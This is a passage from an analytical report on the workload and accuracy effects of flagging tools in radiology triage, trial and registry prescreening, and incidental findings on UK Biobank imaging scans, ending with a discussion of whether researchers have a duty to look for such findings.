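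Elsewhere, the time saved ranges from none to several days. Thompson and colleagues list earlier studies of tools for lung clots that found savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes, only the last statistically significant. For unsuspected clots, one study found that the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes, while another found no significant change. For bleeding in the brain, the review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which the median time to detection fell from 512 to 19 minutes. For collapsed lungs, the Radiology Business article *Real-world use of AI algorithm for collapsed lung cuts radiologist reporting times* reports that the median reporting time fell from 186 to 100 minutes.

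Much of this variation probably reflects how long patients waited beforehand, since a tool cannot save more time than that. Unsuspected clots often appear on routine scans, which can go unread for days. Hospitals that already read urgent scans within the hour have less to gain.

How a flag reaches the radiologist can also affect how long scans wait. The trade publication Health Imaging reported that at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, pop-up notifications of possible brain bleeds, which left the reading list in its original order, had no effect on waits, while reordering the list cut them from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes per examination.

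The software's speed is almost irrelevant. The rib-fracture tool in the emergency department took a median of 10.6 seconds per image, compared with 3.3 hours for the radiologist's report. The study describes this as a more than 1,000-fold reduction in turnaround time, but the two numbers measure different things. The 3.3 hours include nights and backlogs, and a reviewer still has to check a flag that appears after 10.6 seconds, which may not happen for another 3.3 hours.

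### Time spent reading

Triage changes which flags wait longest, but faster reviews would shorten the wait for all of them. When a reviewer is near capacity, small changes in review time have large effects on the wait. In the example with 5.7 flags an hour, cutting the average review from 10 minutes to 9 would reduce the mean time to completion from 3 hours 20 minutes to about an hour. Adding half a minute per review would raise it to 70 hours, so in practice the reviewer would never catch up.

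Turnaround time is a poor guide to reading time because it is largely waiting. *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents*, a conference abstract by Mansuri, Li and colleagues (2025), notes that studies usually measure turnaround and that there is little data on how long radiologists take to interpret a scan. They set out to compare interpretation times for residents and senior radiologists over a year's use of a triage tool.

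Older evidence tends to show that AI saves time. A systematic review published in 2024 covered 48 studies of AI in medical imaging, and 67% of the 33 that measured task time reported a reduction. That percentage counts small and large studies equally, and the tasks varied widely, so a hospital can't use it to predict how much time a particular detector will save. In one of the more favourable results, radiologists who saw an AI platform's output took 22.1% less time to interpret chest CT scans. This saves about an hour per working day, according to Imaging Technology News (2022).

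A detector can speed up most readings and still increase total reading time, because the radiologist has to look again at each false flag. Suppose that software falsely flags eight of 100 head scans and each flag takes two extra minutes to dismiss. To make up those 16 minutes, the radiologist has to save about 10 seconds on each of the other 92 scans. Most of those scans will be normal, so part of the saving would have to come from spending less time checking scans the software had not flagged, which may be reasonable if the software rarely misses a bleed.

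### A survey of teleradiologists

Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 teleradiologists who saw an AI bleed detector's marks overlaid on each scan as they read it. Of these, 18.5% found false alarms acceptably rare, and only 7 (10.8%) agreed that the tool had reduced their reading time. The researchers had chosen in advance to focus on whether the extra time spent on false positives outweighed the benefits, and 22 (33.8%) agreed that it did.

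Twelve of the 23 specialists in brain imaging agreed that the extra time outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists. Specialists may have less to gain from a tool that, according to several comments, mostly found obvious bleeds. The groups are small, though, and Del Gaizo and colleagues treat the difference as a hypothesis for later studies.

Twenty-three respondents thought the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, and 19 would recommend keeping it. A tool that takes up a radiologist's time can still be worth having if it prevents a serious miss, so the answers about time are not enough to decide whether the network should have kept it.

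The survey recorded impressions, and people often misjudge how long a task takes them. A false alarm during a difficult shift is easier to remember than 50 scans on which the tool made no difference. The researchers did not report how many radiologists they invited, so those with strong complaints may be over-represented. They also grouped neutral answers with disagreement, so although 10.8% reported saving time, the other 89.2% did not necessarily work more slowly. Likewise, the 66.2% who did not say that the costs outweighed the benefits may include many with no opinion.

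Self-reports are least reliable when an honest answer would be professionally embarrassing. Only four respondents agreed that they examined a scan less thoroughly when the tool had labelled it negative. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution against treating this as a measure of behaviour, since radiologists may be reluctant to admit this or may not notice it. The confidence interval of 2.4% to 14.8% reflects only the uncertainty from the small sample.

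### Work after the reading

Measuring reading time leaves out the work a flag causes afterwards. In their written comments, some of the teleradiologists described consultations prompted by false alarms. A radiologist who is fairly sure that a bright spot is a harmless calcification may still ask a colleague to look, and the colleague's ten minutes are not counted in the first radiologist's reading time. Twenty-one of the 65 respondents felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, which gives them another reason to seek a second opinion.

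Late flags add more work. Seven comments were complaints that the tool's output was late or unavailable when the radiologist dictated the report. If a flag appears after the report is finished, the radiologist has to reopen the scan and perhaps phone the doctor who ordered it. The call is justified if there is a bleed, but if the flag is false, the radiologist has read the same scan twice unnecessarily.

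Twenty respondents (30.8%) said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions. The survey's 15 questions did not cover tiredness or burnout, so the answers cannot show whether this doubt tires radiologists over a shift or fades once they have dismissed the flag.

Follow-up scans add to the reviewer's queue. If one review in ten leads to another scan that the same reviewer must check, and follow-up scans lead to more at the same rate, 5 original flags an hour become about 5.6 reviews an hour. If each review still takes 10 minutes, the mean time to complete one, including the wait, rises from 1 hour to 2 hours 15 minutes.

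## Reviewing flagged patients for registries, biobanks and trials

Research coordinators rarely have to answer a flag within the hour, so they worry more about total working hours than waiting times. Those hours depend on how many patients drop out between the first search and enrolment. A coordinator confirms which flagged patients are eligible, then staff approach them, ask for their consent and enrol those who agree. This process is called an enrolment funnel because fewer patients remain after each step.

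According to *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025), recruitment accounts for about 32% of the cost of a clinical trial and is the most often cited reason for abandoning a randomised trial.

### From 829 records to eight patients

EMBER-4 is an international trial comparing imlunestrant, a new drug that targets the oestrogen receptor, with standard hormone treatment for early breast cancer. JPS Health Network, a public hospital system in Fort Worth, Texas, used a database query to look for candidates. The query used no AI, only fixed rules applied to diagnosis codes, medication lists and appointments. *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial* (Alkhafaji, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of patients at each step.

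| Step | Found by the query | Found in routine care |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 829 | – |
| Flagged, and reviewed by a coordinator | 123 | – |
| Confirmed eligible | 18 | 3 |
| Consented | 8 | 1 |
| Enrolled | 7 | 1 |

The query's PPV was 15%, so the coordinator read about seven charts for each eligible patient and nearly 18 for each one who joined the trial. The general formula is:

Charts reviewed per enrolled patient = 1 ÷ (PPV × share of eligible patients who enrol)

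Of the 105 flagged patients who were ineligible, 71 had tumours with too low a risk of recurrence. The query couldn't exclude them because tumour size, grade and the number of affected lymph nodes were in scanned pathology reports. Without those 71, the coordinator would have read 52 charts, or about three per eligible patient.

Suppose that a chart takes 30 minutes to review and that each eligible patient takes two hours of phone calls and meetings (both times are invented). The query's 123 flags and 18 eligible patients would then take 97.5 hours, or about 14 hours for each of the seven who enrolled. Removing the 71 charts would reduce this to about nine hours per enrolled patient, as would persuading four more of the 18 eligible patients to join.

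At JPS, the trial lost more patients to refusals than to any fault in the query. Eleven of the 21 eligible patients declined, eight of them after saying that they would discuss the trial with their families. Another missed her appointment and did not answer three calls.

Alkhafaji and colleagues reported the trial's staffing but did not measure the coordinator's time. A half-time research nurse and a half-time research associate worked on the trial, which was open at JPS for almost 17 months. That is roughly 2,900 working hours, or 360 for each patient enrolled. Those hours also covered consent, study visits and paperwork, so chart review was probably a small part of them. At 30 minutes a chart, all 123 reviews would have taken about 2% of the total.

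### Geisinger's aneurysm registry

A registry that follows patients as part of ordinary care loses far fewer of them at the consent step, because they have no experimental treatment to accept or refuse. Geisinger's registry for abdominal aortic aneurysms, the System to Track Abnormalities of Importance Reliably (STAIR), enrolled 8,464 patients from December 2022 to December 2024. Ryer and colleagues followed their status to April 2026.

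Patients enter STAIR's work queue by four routes. A query of problem lists, the coded lists of diagnoses in patients' records, supplied 4,994 of those enrolled (59%). The text model that searches radiology reports supplied 2,454 (29%), doctors' referrals 592 (7%), and a query for patients overdue for a scan 423 (5%). Most of the registry therefore came from a simple search for people already diagnosed, and one in five patients had already had an aneurysm repaired. Such patients can still benefit from a registry, since they may not have their next scan booked. Ryer and colleagues cite another hospital where a text search identified 1,424 patients with an aneurysm, 61% of whom were not under active surveillance.

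A vascular surgery coordinator reviews each case under a surgeon's supervision, checking earlier scans, aneurysm size and the patient's circumstances. Patients with an aorta of 2.6 to 2.9 cm have an ultrasound scan every five years, and those with 3.0 to 3.9 cm have one every two years. Anyone at 4.0 cm or more is referred to a surgeon. These limits are stricter than the guidelines, which allow three years between scans at 3.0 to 3.9 cm and further scans rather than immediate referral at 4.0 cm. Geisinger chose them to standardise the reviews and involve surgeons in good time. They also create work, with 1,744 referrals to vascular surgery among enrolled patients.

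One full-time coordinator ran the programme, with support from existing clinical staff and the engineers who maintained the software. Ryer and colleagues report neither the time per review nor the number of flags the coordinator rejected. Over 25 months, a full-time job comes to about 4,300 hours, or half an hour per enrolled patient for review, phone calls, scan orders and tracking. Checking flags that were then rejected would have left less time for each enrolled patient. If the text model raised five flags for each true finding, as calculated earlier for a prevalence of 1%, and the other routes raised no wrong ones, the coordinator would have had about 18,000 records to check and 14 minutes for each. One person could perhaps manage that if most wrong flags were quick to recognise.

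| Status in April 2026 | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under active surveillance | 4,188 | 49.5% |
| In care outside Geisinger | 2,709 | 32.0% |
| No further routine surveillance because of age or other illness | 623 | 7.4% |
| Died | 387 | 4.6% |
| Declined further follow-up | 293 | 3.5% |
| Could not be reached | 264 | 3.1% |

Every patient has a recorded status, but having a status does not mean the patient completed a scan. "Active surveillance" covers everyone who had not left the programme for a recorded reason. Geisinger sent a handover letter for each patient who moved to outside care but could not confirm whether their scans continued.

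The study had no comparison group and did not show that the registry prevents ruptures or deaths. Surgeons at Geisinger repaired 28 ruptured aneurysms during the study period, none of them in enrolled patients. But patients outside the registry typically arrived as emergencies or transfers from other hospitals, so the ruptures were bound to be concentrated among them. Ryer and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion about prevention from these counts and claim only that the programme is feasible.

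### Chasing overdue scans

At Trinity Health, a hospital group in Michigan, the FIND programme uses software to search radiology reports for phrases such as "recommend" and "further assess" and to record the finding, the follow-up scan and its due date. Nurse navigators watch the list and step in when a scan is late. The patient's doctor gets a reminder when the scan is four weeks overdue, and the programme contacts both doctor and patient at eight weeks. Much of the nurses' workload therefore depends on how many scans are late, whereas STAIR's coordinator reviews every patient who enters the queue.

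In *The FIND Program*, Zaki-Metias, MacLean and colleagues (2023) compared 1,000 patients scanned before the programme reached one hospital with 1,000 scanned afterwards. Completed follow-up rose from 16 of 52 recommended scans (31%) to 34 of 67 (51%), though their table gives 16 of 54 for the earlier period. The largest gain was among emergency patients, whose emergency doctor usually does not arrange their later care.

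The comparison can't separate the effects of the software, the nurses and the new reporting templates that radiologists received as part of the same programme. The templates probably mattered, since the share of incidental findings for which radiologists recommended a scan also rose, from 75% to 96%. Zaki-Metias and colleagues do not report staff hours.

They also found that about a third of followed-up findings were cancerous, suspicious or otherwise important in both periods, and took this to mean that the programme had not increased detection. But more findings were followed up afterwards, so the same share amounted to 12 important findings, compared with seven before, in groups of equal size. These numbers are too small to establish an increase, though they are hardly evidence against one.

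### Prescreening before language models

Software that ranks patients for a trial can, in theory, save reviewers a great deal of reading. Ni, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the efficiency of trial-patient matching*, tested such a system on 55 cancer trials and 215 children treated at Cincinnati Children's Hospital. The system compared the terms in each trial's entry criteria with those in the children's diagnoses and notes. Without the software, an oncologist would have had to review 163 patients per trial to find all those who had enrolled. The software cut this to 24.

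Both figures assume that the oncologist stops after finding the last child who enrolled. A coordinator recruiting for a live trial doesn't know which patient is the last, and so must keep reading or risk missing someone. The stopping rule also guarantees that every enrolled child is found, so the reported sensitivity of 100% doesn't measure the software's performance. The 163 is a weak baseline because it came from filtering patients by age, sex and treatment dates and then putting them in random order. An oncologist who reviewed 76 of the software's top suggestions judged 34 of them correct, including five children eligible for trials they had not joined.

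The same hospital later tried a version of the software in its emergency department, where coordinators have a few hours to find and approach a family. *A Real-Time Automated Patient Screening System for Clinical Trials Eligibility* (Ni, Bermudez and colleagues, 2019) reports 96 two-hour sessions in which an observer followed the coordinators, half of them with the software. Electronic screening took 38.5% of the coordinators' time without the software and 25.6% with it. This is much better evidence than a simulation because it comes from timing real people at work.

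Enrolment rose much less, from an average of 2.7 patients a week per trial in the same period a year earlier to 3.0 with the software, and the increase was statistically significant in only one of six trials. The coordinators spent most of the time they saved on administration and work-related conversations. Introducing studies and obtaining consent took little more than 1% of their time with or without the software. Some flags also came too late to be useful because a doctor filed the note that triggered them after the child had left the emergency department.

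### RECTIFIER

Large language models can assess eligibility from free text, including details that coded fields often don't record, such as symptoms of heart failure. RECTIFIER, a tool built at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, does this for a heart failure trial. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) summarises an accuracy study in which the tool had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 93.9%, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for study staff. If a fifth of patients were eligible, 79% of the tool's selections would be correct, compared with 58% of the staff's.

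Aggarwal and Bhatt also compare the tool's cost of $0.11 per patient with an estimated $34.75 for screening in a conventional late-stage trial. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because staff still have to check the patients the tool selects.

The developers then randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual screening or to RECTIFIER, as reported in Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Each method had a set period to work through the charts. Staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients the tool flagged as eligible. Patient navigators, who did not know which method had selected a patient, then phoned to offer the trial.

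| | RECTIFIER with staff check | Manual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients found | 458 | 284 |
| Enrolled | 35 | 19 |
| Eligible patients per enrolment | 13 | 15 |

Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports that 20.4% of patients in one group and 12.7% in the other were found eligible. Eligible patients were about as likely to enrol in either group, so most of the extra enrolment came from finding more of them in the time allowed. The navigators still had about 13 eligible patients to contact for each one who enrolled, so a hospital that speeds up screening this way will need more staff to call patients.

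The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 54 enrolments in all. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of enrolment rates runs from about 1.05 to 3.2. Three of the researchers hold shares in a related company, so a comparison by an independent group would be valuable. Even so, random assignment and blinded phone calls make this stronger evidence than the two studies from Cincinnati.

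Newer work has mostly measured accuracy. TrialGPT 2.0 ranks trials for a single patient instead of finding patients for a trial. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), clinicians judged the patient eligible for 87% of the ten trials it ranked highest and thought 83% worth pursuing. At that precision, a reviewer rejects one or two suggestions in ten. The researchers also timed clinicians' decisions on nine candidate trials, but they left out the time spent learning the patient's history, which may well take longer. Parikh and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised evaluation of cancer trial prescreening, and Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening* reports that staff working with AI were more accurate. The evaluation used old records, so it cannot show whether more patients would have enrolled.

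In *The Daily Dose* (2026), radiation oncologists who received AI-written patient summaries and trial suggestions believed they were saving a combined 560 minutes a day, but these perceived savings did not consistently correspond to less time spent on charts. Some users also complained of irrelevant trial suggestions.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 studies published up to mid-2024. It classes 77% as retrospective, and fewer than half applied the AI to an actual trial.

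### Biobanks

Staffing figures are harder to find for biobanks than for trials, partly because many biobanks have little need for prescreening. Ni and colleagues excluded repository studies, the closest equivalent to biobanks among their hospital's cancer studies, from the 2015 comparison because these customarily enrolled every patient. If everyone is eligible, PPV is 100%, and the number of people staff approach per participant depends only on the share who agree. In EMBER-4, 39% of the eligible patients identified by query enrolled. At that rate, staff would approach 2.6 people for each participant. They would spend their time on invitations and consent, and later on any findings in participants' scans.

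A biobank for a single disease needs the same kind of review as STAIR. *Near Real-time Natural Language Processing for the Extraction of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm* (Gaviria-Valencia, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule-based text model for aneurysms, built at the Mayo Clinic, and suggests using it to assemble research cohorts automatically. In its last test, on 120 reports, the model wrongly flagged one report and missed three aneurysms. Two of the missed reports described a known aneurysm with "no" signs of rupture and "no" significant change, and the model applied the negation to the aneurysm itself.

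### Enrolling the wrong person

A wrong flag can harm the patient if the reviewer misses it. Among the patients whom the EMBER-4 query flagged, 11 had a history of deep vein thrombosis and four had a heart or circulatory condition that ruled them out. Trial protocols usually contain such exclusions to protect patients, so a reviewer who overlooks one could expose someone to a drug that the trial's designers thought unsafe for them. At JPS, the principal investigator confirmed each of the coordinator's decisions. Approaching an ineligible patient without enrolling them does less harm, although a patient with cancer may be bitterly disappointed to learn that they can't join the trial.

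Wrong enrolments also make treatment effects harder to detect. If 10% of the people in a trial lack the condition and the treatment does nothing for them, the average effect shrinks to 90% of its size in people who have the condition. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the trial would need 1 ÷ 0.9² ≈ 1.23 times as many people, or about 23% more.

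In a registry, the entry rule can cause similar trouble even when reviewers follow it correctly. Geisinger compared STAIR with automated measurements for the 2,894 enrolled patients who had a suitable CT scan. Only 3.2% had an aorta narrower than 2.6 cm, the registry's lower limit, which suggests that the coordinator enrolled few patients by mistake. But 19% measured less than 3.0 cm, the usual threshold for an aneurysm. Geisinger follows these patients on purpose, but if slightly widened aortas carry less risk, a researcher who treated everyone in the registry as having an aneurysm would underestimate how fast aneurysms grow or how often they rupture.

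### Patients nobody reviews

Reviewing a list of flagged patients can remove wrong flags but cannot find patients the software missed. Geisinger's comparison with CT measurements covered only enrolled patients, so it could not reveal missed aneurysms. At JPS, clinicians happened to find three eligible patients whom the query had missed. Two lacked a code for oestrogen-receptor-positive cancer, and the third was taking a hormone drug that was not on her medication list. Nobody reviewed all of the other 706 records. The query found 18 of the 21 known eligible patients (86%), but Alkhafaji and colleagues rightly do not call this the query's sensitivity, because the number of eligible patients whom everyone missed is unknown.

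To find that number, somebody has to read the unflagged records. Wadia, Akgun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Natural Language Processing and Manual Coding*, did so for a random sample of 446 chest CT reports from a US veterans' health system. The health system used both codes that radiologists entered by hand and text-processing software to list patients to track for possible lung cancer.

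| Method | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' codes | 51.5% | 88.9% |
| Text software | 77.3% | 88.4% |
| Either of them | 92.3% | 87.0% |

A coordinator who reviewed only the coded patients would have found nearly nine in ten flags correct and had no reason to suspect that the list was missing half of the patients who needed follow-up. The codes picked up only 37.8% of the suspicious reports when doctors had ordered the scan for a reason other than cancer, compared with 54.9% when cancer was the reason. A registry built from the codes would therefore over-represent patients whose scans were ordered because of cancer.

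The size of the resulting error depends on how many patients are missing and how much they differ from those found:

Error in the registry's average = share missed × (average of those found − average of those missed)

If a registry misses 30% of aneurysms, and these are on average 0.5 cm smaller than the rest, its average diameter will be 0.15 cm too high, however carefully the coordinator reviews each flag. Missing 30% is realistic, as Yin and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 0.70 (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.84) for AI tools that identify groups of patients for trials.

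Missing patients damage a randomised trial less than a registry or biobank. Random assignment after enrolment keeps the comparison between treatments fair, although the result may not apply to people unlike those enrolled. A registry or biobank has no such protection if researchers use it to estimate how common a condition is or how it progresses, and every later study that uses the same list will have the same error.

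The EMBER-4 query deliberately excluded patients with no cancer appointment in the past year. It also excluded patients whose preferred language was neither English nor Spanish, because the consent forms came only in those languages. Patients covered by the county's charity programme made up 23% of the records searched but 14% of those flagged. Alkhafaji and colleagues do not explain this drop, though they warn that the appointment rule may have excluded people with less regular care. Hispanic patients made up 29% of the records searched and six of the eight patients enrolled.

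Manual recruitment is selective too, and probably more so. Staff can read only a fraction of the charts, and doctors refer the patients who come to mind. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* suggests that screening every patient for many trials could bring in more of the older, rural and minority patients whom cancer trials often miss. This is plausible but has had little testing. Only 14% of the studies that Yin and colleagues reviewed addressed bias. Mass General Brigham found no significant differences in race, ethnicity or gender between patients enrolled through RECTIFIER and those enrolled manually, but with 54 patients it could have detected only a very large difference.

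A programme with two independent routes for finding patients can estimate how many both have missed without reading every record. In the veterans' sample, the codes found about 168 of the suspicious reports and the software found about 252, with about 119 on both lists. The software therefore found 71% of the coded reports. If it found the same share of all suspicious reports, there were about 356, compared with the 326 that Wadia and colleagues counted by hand. The method fails if both routes tend to miss the same patients, and the programme must record every route by which each patient could have entered. STAIR's published figures give only one route per patient.

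The alternative is to review a random sample of unflagged records, which takes a lot of work when few patients are eligible. If the JPS coordinator had read 100 of the 706 unflagged charts and found nobody eligible, the rest could still have included up to about 20 eligible patients (at 95% confidence), nearly as many as the 21 the hospital knew about.

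## Checking incidental findings on biobank scans

Few programmes check all the cases that nobody flagged. UK Biobank, which follows the health of 500,000 British volunteers, did so for the first 1,000 people in its imaging study. The study scans the brain, heart and body with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and the bones with low-dose X-rays. It reached its target of 100,000 participants in 2025, according to the Society of Radiographers' *UK’s largest imaging scheme hits landmark of 100,000 people scanned* (2025).

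UK Biobank scans mostly healthy volunteers for research, but some scans show signs of a disease that nobody was looking for. UK Biobank tells participants about a finding only if it is potentially serious, meaning that the suspected condition could shorten their life or substantially affect major body functions or quality of life. The scan alone often cannot show whether a participant has the condition, partly because UK Biobank chose scan settings that suit research measurements rather than diagnosis.

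### Flagging compared with reading every scan

Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*, tested two ways of checking the 1,000 participants, whose average age was 62. In the first, the radiographers who operated the scanners, rather than software, flagged anything worrying they happened to notice, and a radiologist reviewed the flagged images. The radiographers had no specific training in interpreting images, and UK Biobank did not tell them either to search for abnormalities or to avoid looking for them. In the second, radiologists read every scan. Neither group knew the other's opinions. The researchers used questionnaires and doctors' letters to find out what each finding turned out to be.

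| | Radiographers flag, radiologist confirms | Radiologist reads every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants whose scans a radiologist had to check | 66 | 1,000 |
| Participants with a potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Serious final diagnoses among them | 5 | 21 |
| PPV for a serious diagnosis | 28% | 12% |
| Sensitivity relative to full reading | 24% | 100% by definition |

On full reading, radiologists found 16 serious diagnoses that the radiographers had missed, including three lung tumours, two pituitary tumours and an abdominal aortic aneurysm. To find them, they had to check the scans of 934 more participants, and UK Biobank sent 161 more people a worrying letter. That is about 58 more participants checked and ten more letters sent for each extra diagnosis.

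With only 21 serious diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for the radiographers' sensitivity runs from about 8% to 47%. The radiographers also knew that radiologists would read every scan, which could have made them less careful. A later study suggests that knowing this made little difference. Gibson, Nolan and colleagues (2019), in *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses*, followed the next 6,334 participants, whose scans a radiologist saw only if a radiographer had flagged them. Flagging led to 33 serious diagnoses, or 0.5% of participants, the same rate as before. If full reading would have found serious conditions in 2.1% of this group, as it did in the first 1,000 participants, the radiographers again caught about a quarter of them.

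A biobank can use different methods for different scans. The heart and brain scans accounted for 17 of the 21 serious diagnoses and about 100 of the 179 people with findings. The other 80 or so people had findings only on their body or bone scans, and four of them had a serious diagnosis. If radiologists had read only the heart and brain scans and relied on flags for the rest, UK Biobank would have sent far fewer letters but missed those four diagnoses, including the abdominal aortic aneurysm.

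### The radiologists' workload

*The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* (Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues, 2020) reports that each of UK Biobank's four centres scanned about 17 people a day when fully operational. Four outside radiologists, who between them covered the brain, heart, abdomen and bones, reviewed the scans that radiographers flagged. If radiographers flagged 6.6% of participants, as they did in the first 1,000, the radiologists would receive four or five cases a day across all centres. If the radiologists reviewed every participant's scans, they would receive 68. Assuming, for illustration, 15 minutes per participant, reviewing everyone would take 17 hours a day, compared with a little over one hour for flagged cases alone.

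Gibson and colleagues say that UK Biobank did not consider cost-effectiveness when it designed its incidental findings policy. The argument for flagging findings depended on what happened to participants after they were notified by letter.

### After the letter

Of the 170 participants with follow-up data, 153 (90%) had further assessment. Doctors ordered more scans for 134 of them and referred 109 to a specialist. Twenty-three had an invasive procedure or an operation, and 12 of those turned out to have nothing serious.

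Among the 124 participants who answered questions about the effect on their lives, 21 (17%) reported an effect on their own or their family's emotional wellbeing, 11 on insurance or finances, and seven on work or daily activities. One participant with a serious diagnosis felt "mugged by medical technology". The 17% figure probably understates the distress, because participants mentioned worry in written comments in a further 62 cases.

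Even so, 142 of 145 were glad that UK Biobank had told them. This is weak evidence that the letters helped them, since people may well be glad to learn that a shadow on a scan is harmless even if they would never have worried about it without the letter. Their family doctors were more divided. Of the 86 who gave an opinion, 51 thought the patient had benefited overall and 35 thought the patient had been harmed.

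Gibson and colleagues projected these results to all 100,000 participants. Full reading would find serious disease in 2,100 people, compared with 500 under flagging, but would also alarm 15,800 people who had nothing serious, compared with 1,300. They concluded that flagging was the more justifiable policy, and UK Biobank kept it. They could not calculate the cost to the health service because the questionnaires did not record participants' use of it in enough detail. Much of the case for full reading depends on whether earlier diagnosis helps patients, and they could not establish whether it had helped the 21 people with serious conditions.

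### What a human flagger predicts about software

The radiographers' 24% is weak evidence of how sensitive software would be. Radiographers notice some abnormalities by chance while busy running the scanner, whereas software would process every image in the same way, at a threshold the biobank could adjust.

Human flaggers also differ in how often they flag scans. At the University of Wisconsin, a neuroradiologist read every research brain scan, and scanning staff and researchers could note concerns beforehand. *Incidental Findings from 16,400 Brain MRI Examinations of Research Volunteers* (Rowley, Paukner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the staff flagged 133 scans, or 0.8%, compared with 6.6% of participants at UK Biobank. The neuroradiologists recommended follow-up for 614 scans, of which the staff had flagged 22, giving a sensitivity of 3.6% and a PPV of 17%. Rowley and colleagues put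 the detection rate below 1%, but they divide by all abnormal scans, including those that needed no follow-up. They acknowledge that staff may have looked less carefully because a specialist would read the scan anyway.

The UK Biobank comparison is more useful for predicting what happens after a flag. If software flagged everything a radiologist would consider potentially serious, the radiologist would confirm the same 179 cases from the same research images, and 158 people would again get a letter about something that was not serious or stayed uncertain. To do better, the software would have to distinguish serious from harmless findings that look alike to a radiologist. It would probably have to learn this from final diagnoses, and the first 7,334 participants had only 54 serious ones, spread over many conditions.

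A tool that looked only for serious disease might not overload the reviewers. If its sensitivity and specificity were both a hypothetical 90%, it would raise about 19 correct flags and 98 wrong ones per 1,000 participants, so radiologists would check about six flags for each true finding. Across UK Biobank's four centres, they would check eight cases a day, nearly twice as many as the radiographers sent but far fewer than 68.

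No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this workload in research volunteers. The closest work uses hospital scans. For *Evaluation of AI-Powered Routine Screening of Clinically Acquired cMRIs*, Schmidt, Stahl and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial brain aneurysm detector on 907 MRI examinations of patients not known to have an aneurysm, and neuroradiologists reassessed the scans. A companion study, *Worthwhile or Not?*, reports how many scans the software must screen to uncover one more finding, with a separate figure for findings that might lead to treatment. Biobanks could use the same measure but would need to calculate their own figures, because volunteers are healthier than patients at a university hospital.

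A detector for a single condition would also cover little of what a biobank might find. None of the 21 serious diagnoses at UK Biobank, for example, was a brain aneurysm. King's College London's *AI brain scan model identifies stroke, brain tumours and aneurysms* (2025) announces a broader model that detects many kinds of abnormality on brain MRI, but the model's developers intend it for hospital triage.

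### How other cohorts handle findings

In several imaging cohorts, trained readers check every scan, but the study tells only a few participants about a finding. *Incidental findings on 3 T neuroimaging* describes the Rhineland Study in Germany, where two trained raters independently assess each brain scan and neuroradiologists confirm findings or settle disagreements where needed. They found incidental findings in 867 of 3,589 participants (24%), but the study informed only 46. Of these, 40 had not known about the finding. Nine of those 40 were treated, and 19 were advised to wait and see.

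The Study of Health in Pomerania, also in Germany, had a radiologist in the control room during every scan. A board of clinicians decided which findings to disclose, and participants went to practices outside the university hospital so that board members could not refer them to the members' own clinics. Hosten, Bülow and colleagues (2021), in *SHIP-MR and Radiology*, acknowledge that this sometimes delayed treatment because a practice's older equipment did not show the finding. They also cite a follow-up study in which biopsies became more common after disclosure but revealed few cancers.

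The Canadian Alliance for Healthy Hearts and Minds disclosed only severe structural abnormalities that had a treatment of proven benefit. Luu, Sergeant and colleagues (2021) reported in *The impact of reporting magnetic resonance imaging incidental findings* that, even under this rule, 8.3% of the 8,252 participants had such an abnormality. Of the informed participants who answered a questionnaire, half reported more stress and 3% reported a worse quality of life.

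Cohorts also differ in whether participants may choose not to be told about findings. The Canadian participants had that choice. *Studying variability in human brain aging in a population-based German cohort* explains that the German study 1000BRAINS excludes anyone who does not agree to be told about findings that need medical attention. UK Biobank also requires this agreement, but 158 of 607 participants who answered a questionnaire (26%) wrongly thought they had a choice.

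### Is there a duty to look?

Many ethicists accept that researchers should disclose a clinically significant finding once they have noticed it, but whether they must look for one is more controversial. Koplin, Turner and Savulescu argued in 2020 that the duty of easy rescue requires them to look. In Peter Singer's example of this duty, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life.

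*Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* presents a moderate version of this duty, under which a person ought to act if the burden is reasonably bearable and the expected benefit to others is large relative to it. Koplin and colleagues add that the duty covers only findings that are reliable and useful to the participant, and that it no longer applies if looking for them becomes too expensive.

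In *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, Nix (2026) argues that looking for incidental findings is seldom easy and seldom saves the participant from harm. Reading scans accurately takes radiologists, clinical histories and high-resolution images that most studies cannot afford. A false alarm burdens the participant, and researchers cannot know in advance which alarms are false. Even a correct finding may not help. Nix cites a study of colloid cysts, which can block the flow of fluid in the brain. After ten years, 93 of its 98 patients without symptoms still had not needed surgery.

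Koplin and colleagues could drop such cysts from the list of findings to look for. Nix anticipates this and objects that a few of these patients benefit from surgery, so the list has to be based on weighing harms against benefits rather than on easy rescue.

The dispute is largely about how certain the benefit must be. Nix applies the duty only where the rescuer is virtually certain to help and to impose little burden. The pond case meets that condition, but the moderate version of the duty requires only a large expected benefit, which can justify some false alarms. Nix is right that this requires weighing harms against benefits, but such weighing seems compatible with the moderate duty.

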